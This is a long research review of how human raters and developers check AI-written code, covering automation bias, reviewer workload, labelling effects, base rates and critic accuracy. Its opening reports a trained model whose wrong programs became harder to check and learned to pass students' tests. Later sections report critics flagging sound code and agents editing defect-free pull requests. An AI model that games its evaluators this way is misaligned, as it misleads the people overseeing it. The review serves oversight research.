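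The students also looked for code that tends to fail on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the end of a list, but the trained model wrote fewer such lines. Its wrong programs also had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, so students relied more on their tests, which the model had learned to pass.

In terms of the cost-benefit account, the bonus stayed the same but a check became less likely to find the error. A larger bonus can lead people to check longer, but it doesn't help them choose which input to try. The experiment had no group on lower pay, so it cannot show how much the bonus helped. On average, the students used more than nine of their ten minutes, so a longer limit might have helped where a little more effort within the limit did not.

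These students had no critic. A good critic could help in this situation by pointing out a case the rater would not have thought to test. The rater could then run the case and see the failure, which takes little effort and requires no trust in the critic. This works only if the critic finds the flaw and the rater can test the claim. Critiques made no significant difference in CriticGPT's 20-minute experiment, where the critic often missed the bug and raters could not run code.

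### Pressure on working reviewers in 2026

Developers in the flat-fee experiments had little to gain from checking, but also little reason to hurry. Many working reviewers now have too much to review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 41% said that at least half the time they felt pressure to review faster, and 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. Far more respondents said these problems had grown than shrunk since AI-assisted coding arrived.

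Interviewees described feeling pressure because AI lets code authors submit more and larger changes, and some authors can't explain code that an AI wrote for them. One interviewee said they had to merge three changes a week, and another said that people want an approval rather than a review. In the survey, 56% of respondents agreed that code review drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed.

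Respondents who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with the most work had more reason to try it. Most respondents still thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. These answers are self-reported, and only 9% of the people contacted gave usable ones, so developers with strong feelings about code review may be overrepresented.

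Records of what developers do are less worrying, though they measure something different. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined changes written by AI agents in public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written changes. In 40.1% of cases, though, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who requested it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes.

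The two studies are compatible, since a hurried approval still counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues, who found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. So it is unclear whether developers' checking is getting better or worse overall.

### Who has the stronger reason to check?

A developer who approves a faulty change may have to repair it or explain it to users. Raters don't face these consequences, and one who calls the unsafe "/safedir" function correct will probably never hear about it again. Raters who earn a fixed amount per task also gain by finishing quickly.

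*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* gives some support to the idea that a personal stake reduces automation bias. It covers 13 studies that looked for this bias. The seven in which experts did tasks like those in their own jobs found weak evidence of it or none. Five of the studies that did find it used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. The survey suggests that many of these workers had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But the experts also knew more about their tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of skill.

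Developers often face the consequences of a poor review late, if at all. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and by then several people will share the blame. If managers judge developers by how many changes they accept, reviewing slowly counts against a developer immediately. Raters, however, can get feedback from an audit within days, and a laboratory can pay them for accuracy, give them enough time and dismiss those who repeatedly accept false AI comments planted to test them. Few employers could treat developers' everyday reviews this way, because nobody knows in advance which changes are flawed.

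Developers probably have more reason than raters to check when they will have to deal with a failure themselves. A rater who earns an accuracy bonus or is often audited against known answers probably has more reason to check than a developer reviewing a routine change in a long queue. Raters who earn a fixed fee per task and are rarely audited have less reason to check than either, and they most resemble the participants in the flat-fee experiments.

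## Does it matter whose code it is and what the person was asked to do?

Developers may have shaped the code they judge by writing prompts, choosing suggestions and editing, which could make them lenient towards it. They may also have to work with it afterwards, which could make them careful. Neither applies to raters, so it isn't obvious whether ownership should make developers more or less reliant on AI than raters. Studies show that AI weakens developers' feeling that code is theirs, but not how that feeling affects their judgment. Task wording has a clearer effect. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found that reviewers caught more than four times the share of security flaws when they were told to look for them.

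### Having shaped the code

In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had developers work with an AI assistant that gave minimal help, made substantial suggestions or wrote the complete code. The more the assistant contributed, the less the developers felt the code was theirs. They also felt less responsible for it when the assistant gave more than minimal help. Yet they were equally willing in all three conditions to accept accountability for the code in production.

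Students also feel less ownership of code when they use AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) ran an experiment with 55 students. Those who used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for those who could only search the web. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) surveyed 33 students who had a week to build a large application with coding agents. The students credited themselves with half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code. Their feeling of ownership was unrelated to how much of the recorded work the agent had done, but it was stronger among those who had read more of the agent's code. Reading the code may create the feeling, or people who already feel that code is theirs may read more of it.

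Directing an AI may also be enough to make someone somewhat attached to its output. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. A developer who spends an hour steering an agent could therefore grow attached to the code it writes.

None of these studies seems to have tested whether people overlook more flaws in code they feel is theirs. A study could test this by giving flawed functions to the developers who prompted for them and to developers who did not, then comparing how often each group accepts them. But this comparison would not separate attachment from knowledge, because people who make something also learn how it works. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professionals answer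 questions about code they had just written. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% when they had used AI and 100% when they had not. The paper calls this ability "code ownership", but it is closer to understanding. A rater may not have an author's bias, but also starts without the author's knowledge of the code.

### Having to live with it

People say that responsibility makes them more careful. In a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers would give an AI less freedom on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome (summarised by Wu, Wermke and colleagues in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers fixed roughly half of their own defects and said the main reason was a sense of responsibility for their code. Neither result shows that people who are responsible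 for code catch more flaws before accepting it.

Reviewers also care whether somebody else is responsible for the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about changes written by people and by AI. Of these, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause reviewing an AI's change, and 14.6% gave it for a person's change. If doubts remained at the end of the review, 43.9% would block the AI's change and 19.4% would block the person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which apparently uses the same survey, adds that respondents were more willing to review an AI's change if someone would clearly own it after the project accepted it.

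A rater always judges code that no one owns and has no author to ask about it. Raters also usually have to give a verdict even when they have doubts. Raters in the CriticGPT study could decline a task, but they seldom did.

These differences matter less for some developer studies than for others, because participants in experiments often lack the same ties:

| Person | Shaped the code? | Has to live with it? |
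|---|---|---|
| Developer using an assistant at work | Yes | Usually |
| Participant writing code for Perry and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Developer reviewing a colleague's change | Little | Often |
| Participant reviewing code for Tufano and colleagues | No | No |
| Rater | No | No |

The developers in Tufano's study reviewed unfamiliar programs that nobody was going to use, much as raters do. Ownership is therefore no reason to doubt that raters would also stay close to a list they were given. It is a better reason to be cautious about applying Perry's results to raters, because Perry's participants had asked for the code they accepted. It is also a better reason for caution about field studies, where developers may have to repair the code they approve.

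### Does it matter that people know an AI wrote the code?

Raters know they are judging a model's work, but many studies of code review use code that appears to come from a person. If people check AI-written code differently, results from those studies might not apply to raters. Several experiments have tested whether they do by changing only the label on the code.

In Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed. The researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, with each passage labeled for some participants but not others.

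Participants looked longer at passages that had the label. The difference was negligible for very short passages but grew with complexity. On one six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15, or 33%. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

The extra time did not come with a closer reading. Khojah and colleagues measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since longer jumps suggest skimming rather than reading line by line. The jumps were about as long with the label as without it, even though many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly. But jump length is only an indirect measure of care, because a person can think hard about a line without moving their eyes differently.

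The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so it may have done more than identify the source. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some compared it with the code to see whether the tool had done what was asked, which takes time regardless of who wrote the code. Others changed what they looked for. One test manager expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people but cause more quality problems, while less trusting participants concentrated on the logic.

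Khojah and colleagues inserted faults into the files but did not measure whether participants found them, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The study therefore shows that a label attracts attention, but not that it improves judgment. Participants who spent more time may have checked the code better, or may only have hesitated longer before reaching the same verdict.

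An earlier and much smaller experiment did measure verdicts. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) had ten students each review six bug fixes for a Java program that draws charts. The researchers randomly attributed three fixes to a repair tool and three to an invented programmer.

| | Labeled as machine-written | Labeled as human-written |
|---|---|---|
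| Fixes accepted | 60% | 52% |
| Correct verdicts | 65% | 60% |
| Average time per fix | 348 seconds | 350 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 30 verdicts per label, only a very large effect would have been. The students did spend more time on the tests when they thought a machine had written the fix, and more on the surrounding program code when they thought a person had. Unlike Khojah's participants, they did not spend longer overall. This could be because Khojah's files came without tests, so reviewers had little to examine except the code itself.

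In the largest of these experiments, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated four pieces of code. An accompanying message said whether the author had used AI, which made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or the author. They did rate the same code lower on quality, readability and security when its author was labelled junior. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated authors who had used AI as less competent, almost entirely because of low ratings from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Raters who judge model output every day are probably more like the Microsoft engineers.

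Ratings can stay the same while people miss more bugs, so the most relevant experiment is one that recorded whether people accepted incorrect code. Rahman and colleagues describe such an experiment, in which Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experiment varied whether the revision was correct, whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI, and how complex the code was. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, and developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This fits the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which students accepted more wrong programs after the model's training had made its programs harder to read.

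Some evidence points the other way. In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 28 people check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, and told only half of them its source. According to Rahman and colleagues, knowing the source led people to do more of some kinds of checking and to perform better. Repairing code requires closer study than accepting or rejecting it, so extra attention may help more with repair.

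On balance, knowing that an AI wrote the code seems to change where people look more than what they decide. That alone should therefore not stop results from reviews of human-written code from applying to raters. But these experiments varied who appeared to have written the code, and a rater also has to decide how much to trust the critic. People might treat the same list of faults differently if they thought a senior engineer had written it.

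### What the wording tells people to look for

The tasks in these studies give people different goals, even when the code is the same. A developer solving a problem needs code that works and can reasonably stop once the program runs. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a change looks for a reason to object and can move on if there seems to be none. A rater scoring an answer can give an overall judgment without finding any particular flaw. Being told to list what is wrong implies that something is wrong, and a rater may worry that an empty list looks like unfinished work.

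The best controlled evidence on the wording of instructions comes from Braz and colleagues. They gave 150 people, most of them working software engineers, a 160-line Java change that registered users for a website. The code had two security flaws: it wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Some participants received only a general request to review the code. Others were also told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and some of these received a checklist.

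| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for security issues, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for security issues, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper's abstract says that the instruction made detection eight times as probable, but that figure is an odds ratio. For the two flaws combined, the detection rate was 12% without the instruction (8 of 66) and 54% with it (44 of 82), about four and a half times as high. That is still a very large effect for a change in wording. Neither checklist added a significant improvement, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the code.

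Many people who missed the flaws could evidently have found them. Those with the general instructions often said they had been thinking about other things, such as the code's structure and readability. Some apparent overreliance among developers may have the same cause. A developer who accepts an assistant's unsafe "/safedir" check may never have considered whether it was secure, let alone trusted the assistant on that.

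The instruction could not make up for a lack of knowledge or experience, which was the most common explanation among reviewers who had been looking for security issues and still missed the MD5 flaw. The experiment's main measure was whether reviewers found the two flaws, so the results above do not show whether the instruction also led them to report more flaws that did not exist. The results also do not show whether people looking for security flaws overlook ordinary bugs, because the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code.

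The wording of instructions has a similar effect on people who write code. Braz and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 students programmed a system that stored passwords. None of the 20 students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were explicitly asked for security achieved at least some.

The same person may check carefully in one task and carelessly in another. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without a close look. These actions can delete data or expose secrets. The figure is self-reported, but it suggests that care in one task can be a poor guide to care in another. How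 a developer handles an agent's permission requests may therefore be weak evidence of how a rater would score its code.

### What a critic's comments add to the instructions

A laboratory may ask a rater only to score an answer, but a rater who sees a critique next to it also learns that flaws are likely. The critique works like Braz's security instruction, but it also names a particular flaw and often its location. Braz and colleagues cite a similar earlier experiment of their own, in which many developers missed a common vulnerability and a significant number of them found it after learning that it was there. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the code a second time without being told about the vulnerability, so some of these developers might have found it anyway.

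A true comment from the critic can give a rater information that a general instruction can't. For example, it could explain why MD5 is unsafe to a rater who has never heard of the problem. But that rater is also the least able to recognise a false comment about encryption, so the critic helps most when the rater is least able to check what it says.

Comments can reduce acceptance of bad code in two ways. They can help the rater see a flaw, or they can make the rater readier to reject anything. Suppose a rater without a critic judges 100 flawed and 100 sound programs, and rejects 60 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones. With a critic, the rater rejects 75 of the flawed and 25 of the sound ones:

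correct verdicts without the critic = 60 + 90 = 150

correct verdicts with the critic = 75 + 75 = 150.

The rater accepts 15 fewer flawed programs and rejects 15 more sound ones. An experiment using only flawed programs would show a clear improvement, even though the rater had become stricter without becoming more accurate. Saunders's raters gave lower scores when they had critiques, which could likewise reflect better judgment, greater strictness or both.

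The form can add to this pressure. Butler and colleagues at first let engineers submit reviews without comments, but some engineers left none even on code with inserted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. One of the four programs had no inserted bugs, and a reviewer who has to comment on sound code may have little to offer except a nitpick.

Raters may also stop treating a critic's comments as a warning if it comments on nearly every answer. A lack of comments then stands out more, so a rater who normally sees four comments and now sees none may search the program less than they would have without a critic.

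### What different kinds of answer can reveal

Raters may give a score, choose between two answers or edit a list of comments. To measure overreliance, researchers need to know which mistakes each of these tasks can hide.

| The rater's answer | Sign of accepting a false alarm | Sign of trusting the critic's silence | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for one program | The score is too low | The score is too high | Both mistakes at once can cancel out |
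| A choice between two programs | The rater rejects the better program | The rater picks the worse program | Which of the two mistakes caused a wrong choice |
| An edited list of comments | The false comment stays on the list | The missing flaw stays off the list | Whether the mistake affected the rater's verdict |

Suppose a program deserves 3 out of 7 because of one serious flaw, but the critic misses that flaw and reports an equally serious one that does not exist. A rater who believes the critic and looks no further gives the program a 3. The score is right, but the rater has accepted a false flaw and missed the real one, and so would be no help to anyone trying to repair the program.

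Asking a rater to choose between two programs removes the effect of general strictness. If critiques lead the rater to take two points off every program, the better one still scores higher. This helps a laboratory that only needs to know which program is better. But a choice also hides any mistake that doesn't change the order. A rater who believes one false alarm about each program may still pick the right one. When the rater picks the wrong one, the critic may have reported a nonexistent flaw in the better program, missed a real one in the worse program, or both, and the choice alone can't show which error misled the rater.

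Of the three, only an edited list shows how the rater treated each comment. Researchers who know the program's real flaws can count the false comments the rater kept and the flaws the rater failed to add, but they still need unaided reviews of the same program for comparison. The edits also depend on effort, since a rater may keep a doubtful comment because it is already on the form, or notice a flaw and not bother to describe it.

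Asking raters for a score as well as a list would help separate these explanations. If a rater keeps a false comment but scores the program as highly as unaided raters do, the comment probably had little effect on the score. If the rater's score is lower than theirs, the rater seems to have believed the comment.

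## How does the share of flawed code change the effect of deferring to a critic?

Most of the code in the experiments on CriticGPT and on code review contained a flaw. This favors a critic that reports too many flaws, because most of the code it flags is then actually flawed. When most of the code is sound, a rater who defers to the same critic can make more mistakes than one who works alone.

### The same critic at two base rates

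The base rate is the share of the code being judged that contains a real flaw. In an invented example, a critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones. A rater working without the critic flags 50% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. A rater who defers completely rejects whatever the critic flags and accepts everything else.

For 1,000 answers,

wrong verdicts = 1,000 × [b × (1 − h) + (1 − b) × f],

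where b is the base rate, h is the share of flawed answers flagged and f is the share of sound answers flagged. If 60% of the answers are flawed, deferring gives 1,000 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 240 wrong verdicts, and working alone gives 340. If 10% are flawed, deferring gives 290 and working alone gives 140.

| | 60% flawed | 40% flawed | 10% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring rater: misses | 120 | 80 | 20 |
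| Deferring rater: false alarms | 120 | 180 | 270 |
| Deferring rater: all wrong verdicts | 240 | 260 | 290 |
| Unaided rater: misses | 300 | 200 | 50 |
| Unaided rater: false alarms | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Unaided rater: all wrong verdicts | 340 | 260 | 140 |
| Share of the critic's flags that are right | 80% | 64% | 23% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are flawed | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The two raters do equally well at a base rate of

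If a critic catches more flaws than the rater but also raises more false alarms, deferring to it improves accuracy only when enough of the code is flawed. Suppose the critic flags 30 percentage points more of the flawed code than the rater does, and 20 points more of the correct code. Deferring then leaves overall accuracy unchanged when 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40% of the code is flawed. Accuracy rises if the share is higher and falls if it is lower.

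Above 40%, the flaws that the critic catches outweigh its extra false alarms. Below 40%, they don't.

The kind of mistake changes more than the total. At 60%, the deferring rater's mistakes are half misses and half false alarms, but at 10% nearly all of them are false alarms. The share of the critic's flags that are right is

b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f],

which falls from 80% to about 23%, although the critic itself hasn't changed. Its silence becomes more trustworthy, since only 3% of unflagged answers are flawed at the lower base rate. An experiment in which most programs are flawed therefore understates the harm of believing a critic's complaints and overstates the harm of trusting its silence.

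Minimizing wrong verdicts is not always the right goal. When 10% of answers are flawed, a rater who accepted every answer would make only 100 mistakes, fewer than either rater in the table, but the laboratory would learn nothing from the verdicts. Deferring to the critic avoids 30 of the unaided rater's misses but adds 180 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm.

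A developer who accepts all of an assistant's code makes a mistake whenever the code is flawed, which means 600 mistakes in 1,000 samples if 60% are flawed and 100 if 10% are. As models write better code, this habit does less harm, while deferring to this critic does slightly more. The size of the harm measured in developers therefore can't simply be applied to raters, even if both groups defer equally often.

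### How much code is flawed in practice?

In CriticGPT's tests with known bugs, all the code was flawed. The large majority of its training data was also flawed, because contractors had inserted bugs into it. McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs partly because many unaltered answers contain no severe problem, so a critic learns little from them.

The best available figures for ordinary model output come from programming problems with tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz et al., 2025) used 492 solutions to interview-style problems, written by three AI tools from around January 2023. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) had two much newer models solve 116 medium and hard contest problems. For code review in practice, *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (Khoshnoud, Rezaei Nasab et al., 2022) searched 16,779 accepted pull requests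 from 77 open-source projects for bugs that reviewers had missed.

| Code | Share flawed | What counts as flawed |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT's tests with known bugs | 100% | A bug that a contractor inserted or an earlier rater caught |
| Solutions from early 2023 (Cihan and colleagues) | 52% | Fails a test |
| GPT-5.5's solutions (Xiang and colleagues) | 28% | Fails a test |
| Claude Opus 4.7's solutions (Xiang and colleagues) | 9% | Fails a test |
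| Accepted pull requests (Khoshnoud and colleagues) | At least 1.3% | Someone reported a missed bug afterwards |
| Coding answers that laboratories give to raters now | No published figure found | – |

The figure for pull requests is a minimum. Khoshnoud and colleagues read only the 3,261 pull requests that had comments or reviews dated after acceptance, and found missed bugs in 224. They could not count bugs that nobody noticed or that people discussed elsewhere. Half of the bugs they classified came from one project, Kafka.

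Figures from AI reviewers suggest much higher rates of flawed code before acceptance. OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its coding agent, Codex, and Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed the code after 46% of those comments. If most of the pull requests with comments received only one, roughly a sixth of all those written by Codex contained something the author thought worth changing. The true base rate could be higher, because the reviewer misses some flaws, or lower, because authors sometimes make unnecessary changes.

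The share of flawed code also depends on how much code is under review. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's review tool reports problems in 84% of internal pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. A rater who judges one short function should therefore expect flawed code less often than a developer who reviews a large change.

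The share of flawed code also depends on what counts as a flaw. All of the programs in Mousavi's experiment had a security weakness, although most of those written with Copilot worked. If a rater judged the Copilot programs, the flawed share would be low if the question were whether they work, but 100% if it were whether they are secure.

Laboratories can also raise the share of flawed answers that raters see by choosing which answers to send them. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritizing answers whose critiques had high predicted scores made raters more likely to find a problem and reduced false alarms. In the invented example, if 10% of a laboratory's answers were flawed and it sent raters only the answers that the critic flagged, 23% of the answers they received would be flawed. But the raters would never see the flawed answers that the critic missed.

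### When reviewers break working code

The experiment by Xiang and colleagues is a real counterpart to the invented example. One model wrote a solution, and a second model read it and returned a final program without running any code. That program replaced the original without anyone first checking it for the second model's mistakes.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing solutions repaired | Working solutions broken | Net change |
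|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

When GPT-5.5 revised its own solutions, 28% of which were wrong, it repaired 15 more than it broke. When it revised Claude's, only 9% of which were wrong, it broke 10 more than it repaired. The lower share of wrong solutions explains about two thirds of this difference. If GPT-5.5 had repaired and broken Claude's solutions at the same rates as its own, it would have repaired about six and broken about eight, for a net loss of one or two.

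The rest came from a change in the rates themselves. GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its own failures but only 30% of Claude's, and it broke a larger share of Claude's working programs than of its own. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to see, but it had only ten failures, which is too few to be sure, and at least one of GPT-5.5's failing solutions needed only a formatting correction. Still, when a smaller share of the code is flawed, the flaws may also be harder to find. The invented example leaves this out because it holds the critic's rates constant.

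### What happens to people when flaws are rare?

The invented example also assumes that the rater's own hit rate stays at 50%, but research on visual search suggests that it would fall. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer. Researchers have also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

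In the nearest evidence on data labeling, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of the studies, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of items contained one. When 90% of items did, more than half of their judgments on items without a target were false alarms.

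Combining several people's judgments usually helped, but not in those two conditions. A majority vote reduces a mistake only if each person makes it less than half the time. If three people each miss 55% of flaws independently, their majority vote misses about 57%. So a laboratory that uses several raters per answer could make its results worse where flaws are rare.

Part of this shift is sensible. If the rater in the invented example responded to a 10% base rate by flagging only 30% of flawed answers and 5% of sound ones, misses would rise from 50 to 70 and false alarms would fall from 90 to 45. The rater would make fewer mistakes in total but miss more of the flaws the laboratory hired them to find.

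A critic splits the answers into two groups with different shares of flawed code. At a 10% base rate, the rater gets 350 flagged answers, of which 23% are flawed, and 650 unflagged answers, of which 3% are flawed. Only the rater can catch the flaws in the unflagged answers. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code, raters will be least watchful with these answers, because flaws are rarest there.

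The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and people received feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which contain a known target, did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A laboratory can still use planted tasks with known answers to identify raters who miss flaws, but these tasks may not make raters more watchful.

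No published experiment seems to have varied the share of flawed programs and measured how many flaws reviewers missed. In the closest experiment, by Braz and colleagues, asking reviewers to look for security issues greatly increased detection, but this changed what they expected rather than how often flaws occurred. Part of the low-prevalence effect comes from people answering "nothing there" too quickly. Such quick answers seem less likely when someone spends fifty minutes on one program, as CriticGPT's raters did, and more likely when raters earn a fixed fee for each short task.

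### What happens when most complaints are false?

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most safety alarms are false because designers set them to go off at the slightest deviation. People then comply with them less, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. If a critic's flags were right only 23% of the time, this effect would lead a rater to accept fewer false flags but also to dismiss some correct ones.

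The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment on road hazards in which participants ignored warnings from both more and less reliable systems once false alarms were possible. Some of the driving-simulator studies it reviews found that false alarms reduced compliance, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

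Raters may also be slower than drivers to learn that many alarms are false. A driver soon sees that the road is clear, but a rater who accepts a false claim about an encryption library may never find out, and will go on trusting the critic unless the laboratory gives feedback. Nobody seems to have tested how code reviewers react to different false-alarm rates or different base rates.

### How accurate are current critics?

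To calculate the effect of deferring to a critic, we need to know what share of flawed code it flags and what share of sound code it flags. Benchmarks often report only the first. Jin and Chen (2026) measured both in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether each solution met the task's requirement. In the fullest version of the instructions, which is the closest to what a critic does, a model that answered no also had to explain the fault and fix it.

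| Model and set of tasks | Buggy code rejected | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 99.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 94.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 100% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | Nearly 100% | 87.9% |

On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught almost every bug but rejected more than a third of the correct programs. If 60% of the programs were flawed, about 81% of its rejections would be right, but if only 10% were flawed, that share would fall to 23%, the same as for the invented critic.

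Asking for explanations and fixes usually made models stricter. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it also had to fix the code. The effect was smaller for Claude and inconsistent for some other models. Critics have to explain faults, so a false-alarm rate measured with yes-or-no answers may underestimate how often they flag correct code.

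Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the models' reasons for rejecting correct code, and 48% were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on requirements that the task had not stated. Complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were comparatively rare. A rater can quickly dismiss a complaint about style but has to work through a claim about logic.

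Cihan and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4o, which accepted only 42% of 164 correct reference solutions. Yet its suggested changes broke only about 10% of them. A developer who followed its advice would therefore usually have made an unnecessary but harmless change, whereas a rater who believed its criticism would have marked down correct code.

Both of these studies used models that are now old. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that the five most important comments from the newer Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9% of known bugs in real pull requests, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, but each task had only one known bug, so the benchmark can't show how many of the other comments were right. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) also measures the share of comments that are useful, but all 584 of its pull requests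 contain a known defect. Neither benchmark shows how often a critic flags problems in sound code.

Estimates of the share of AI review comments that are right vary widely. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) introduces a review tool and reports that 25% to 38% of its comments matched a known issue, compared with 7% to 16% of Claude Code's, depending on the model. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of its own tool's findings as incorrect. Both the tools and the measures differ. A benchmark may count a valid comment as wrong because nobody had listed that issue, while an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

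There is only a little evidence on how the latest models treat sound code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked coding agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to review pull requests and fix any problems. Five of the pull requests had no defect, but the agents usually edited the code anyway. When an external checker supplied the list of problems and reported none, they left the code alone. Wynter's company sells the checker, five pull requests is a very small sample, and an unnecessary edit doesn't necessarily break anything. Even so, better models evidently still look for something to fix when their instructions imply that the code has problems.

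### Why planted bugs are a poor guide to natural ones

The share of bugs a critic catches also depends on where the bugs came from. The inserted bugs in the CriticGPT study were harder to catch and more severe than the natural ones, largely because of how the team collected them. Contractors had to get the bugs past a critic that the team updated twice during the work. Contractors paid to insert bugs also have little reason to choose trivial ones.

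The natural bugs were selected in the opposite way, because the set included only bugs that a rater had already caught. The comparison therefore shows that inserted bugs were harder than natural bugs someone had noticed, but not that they were harder than the overlooked ones, which a laboratory most needs its raters to find.

Some inserted bugs are easy for models to catch. Many of the bugs Jin and Chen used were small faults in short functions, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly all of them. Claude Opus 5 is a much stronger model, but it caught only 71.9% of natural bugs in real projects. One reason is that real bugs often depend on code elsewhere. An agent's odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. On one company's private projects, where fewer bugs were visible in this way, detection fell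 by up to 25.5%.

Wynter found the same contrast among planted defects. Agents working without the checker repaired nearly all the defects that were apparent from the code, but when a defect broke one of the project's architectural rules, they repaired it in fewer than half of their attempts. Raters who see only a question and a short answer would probably have the same difficulty, since they too lack information about the rest of the project.

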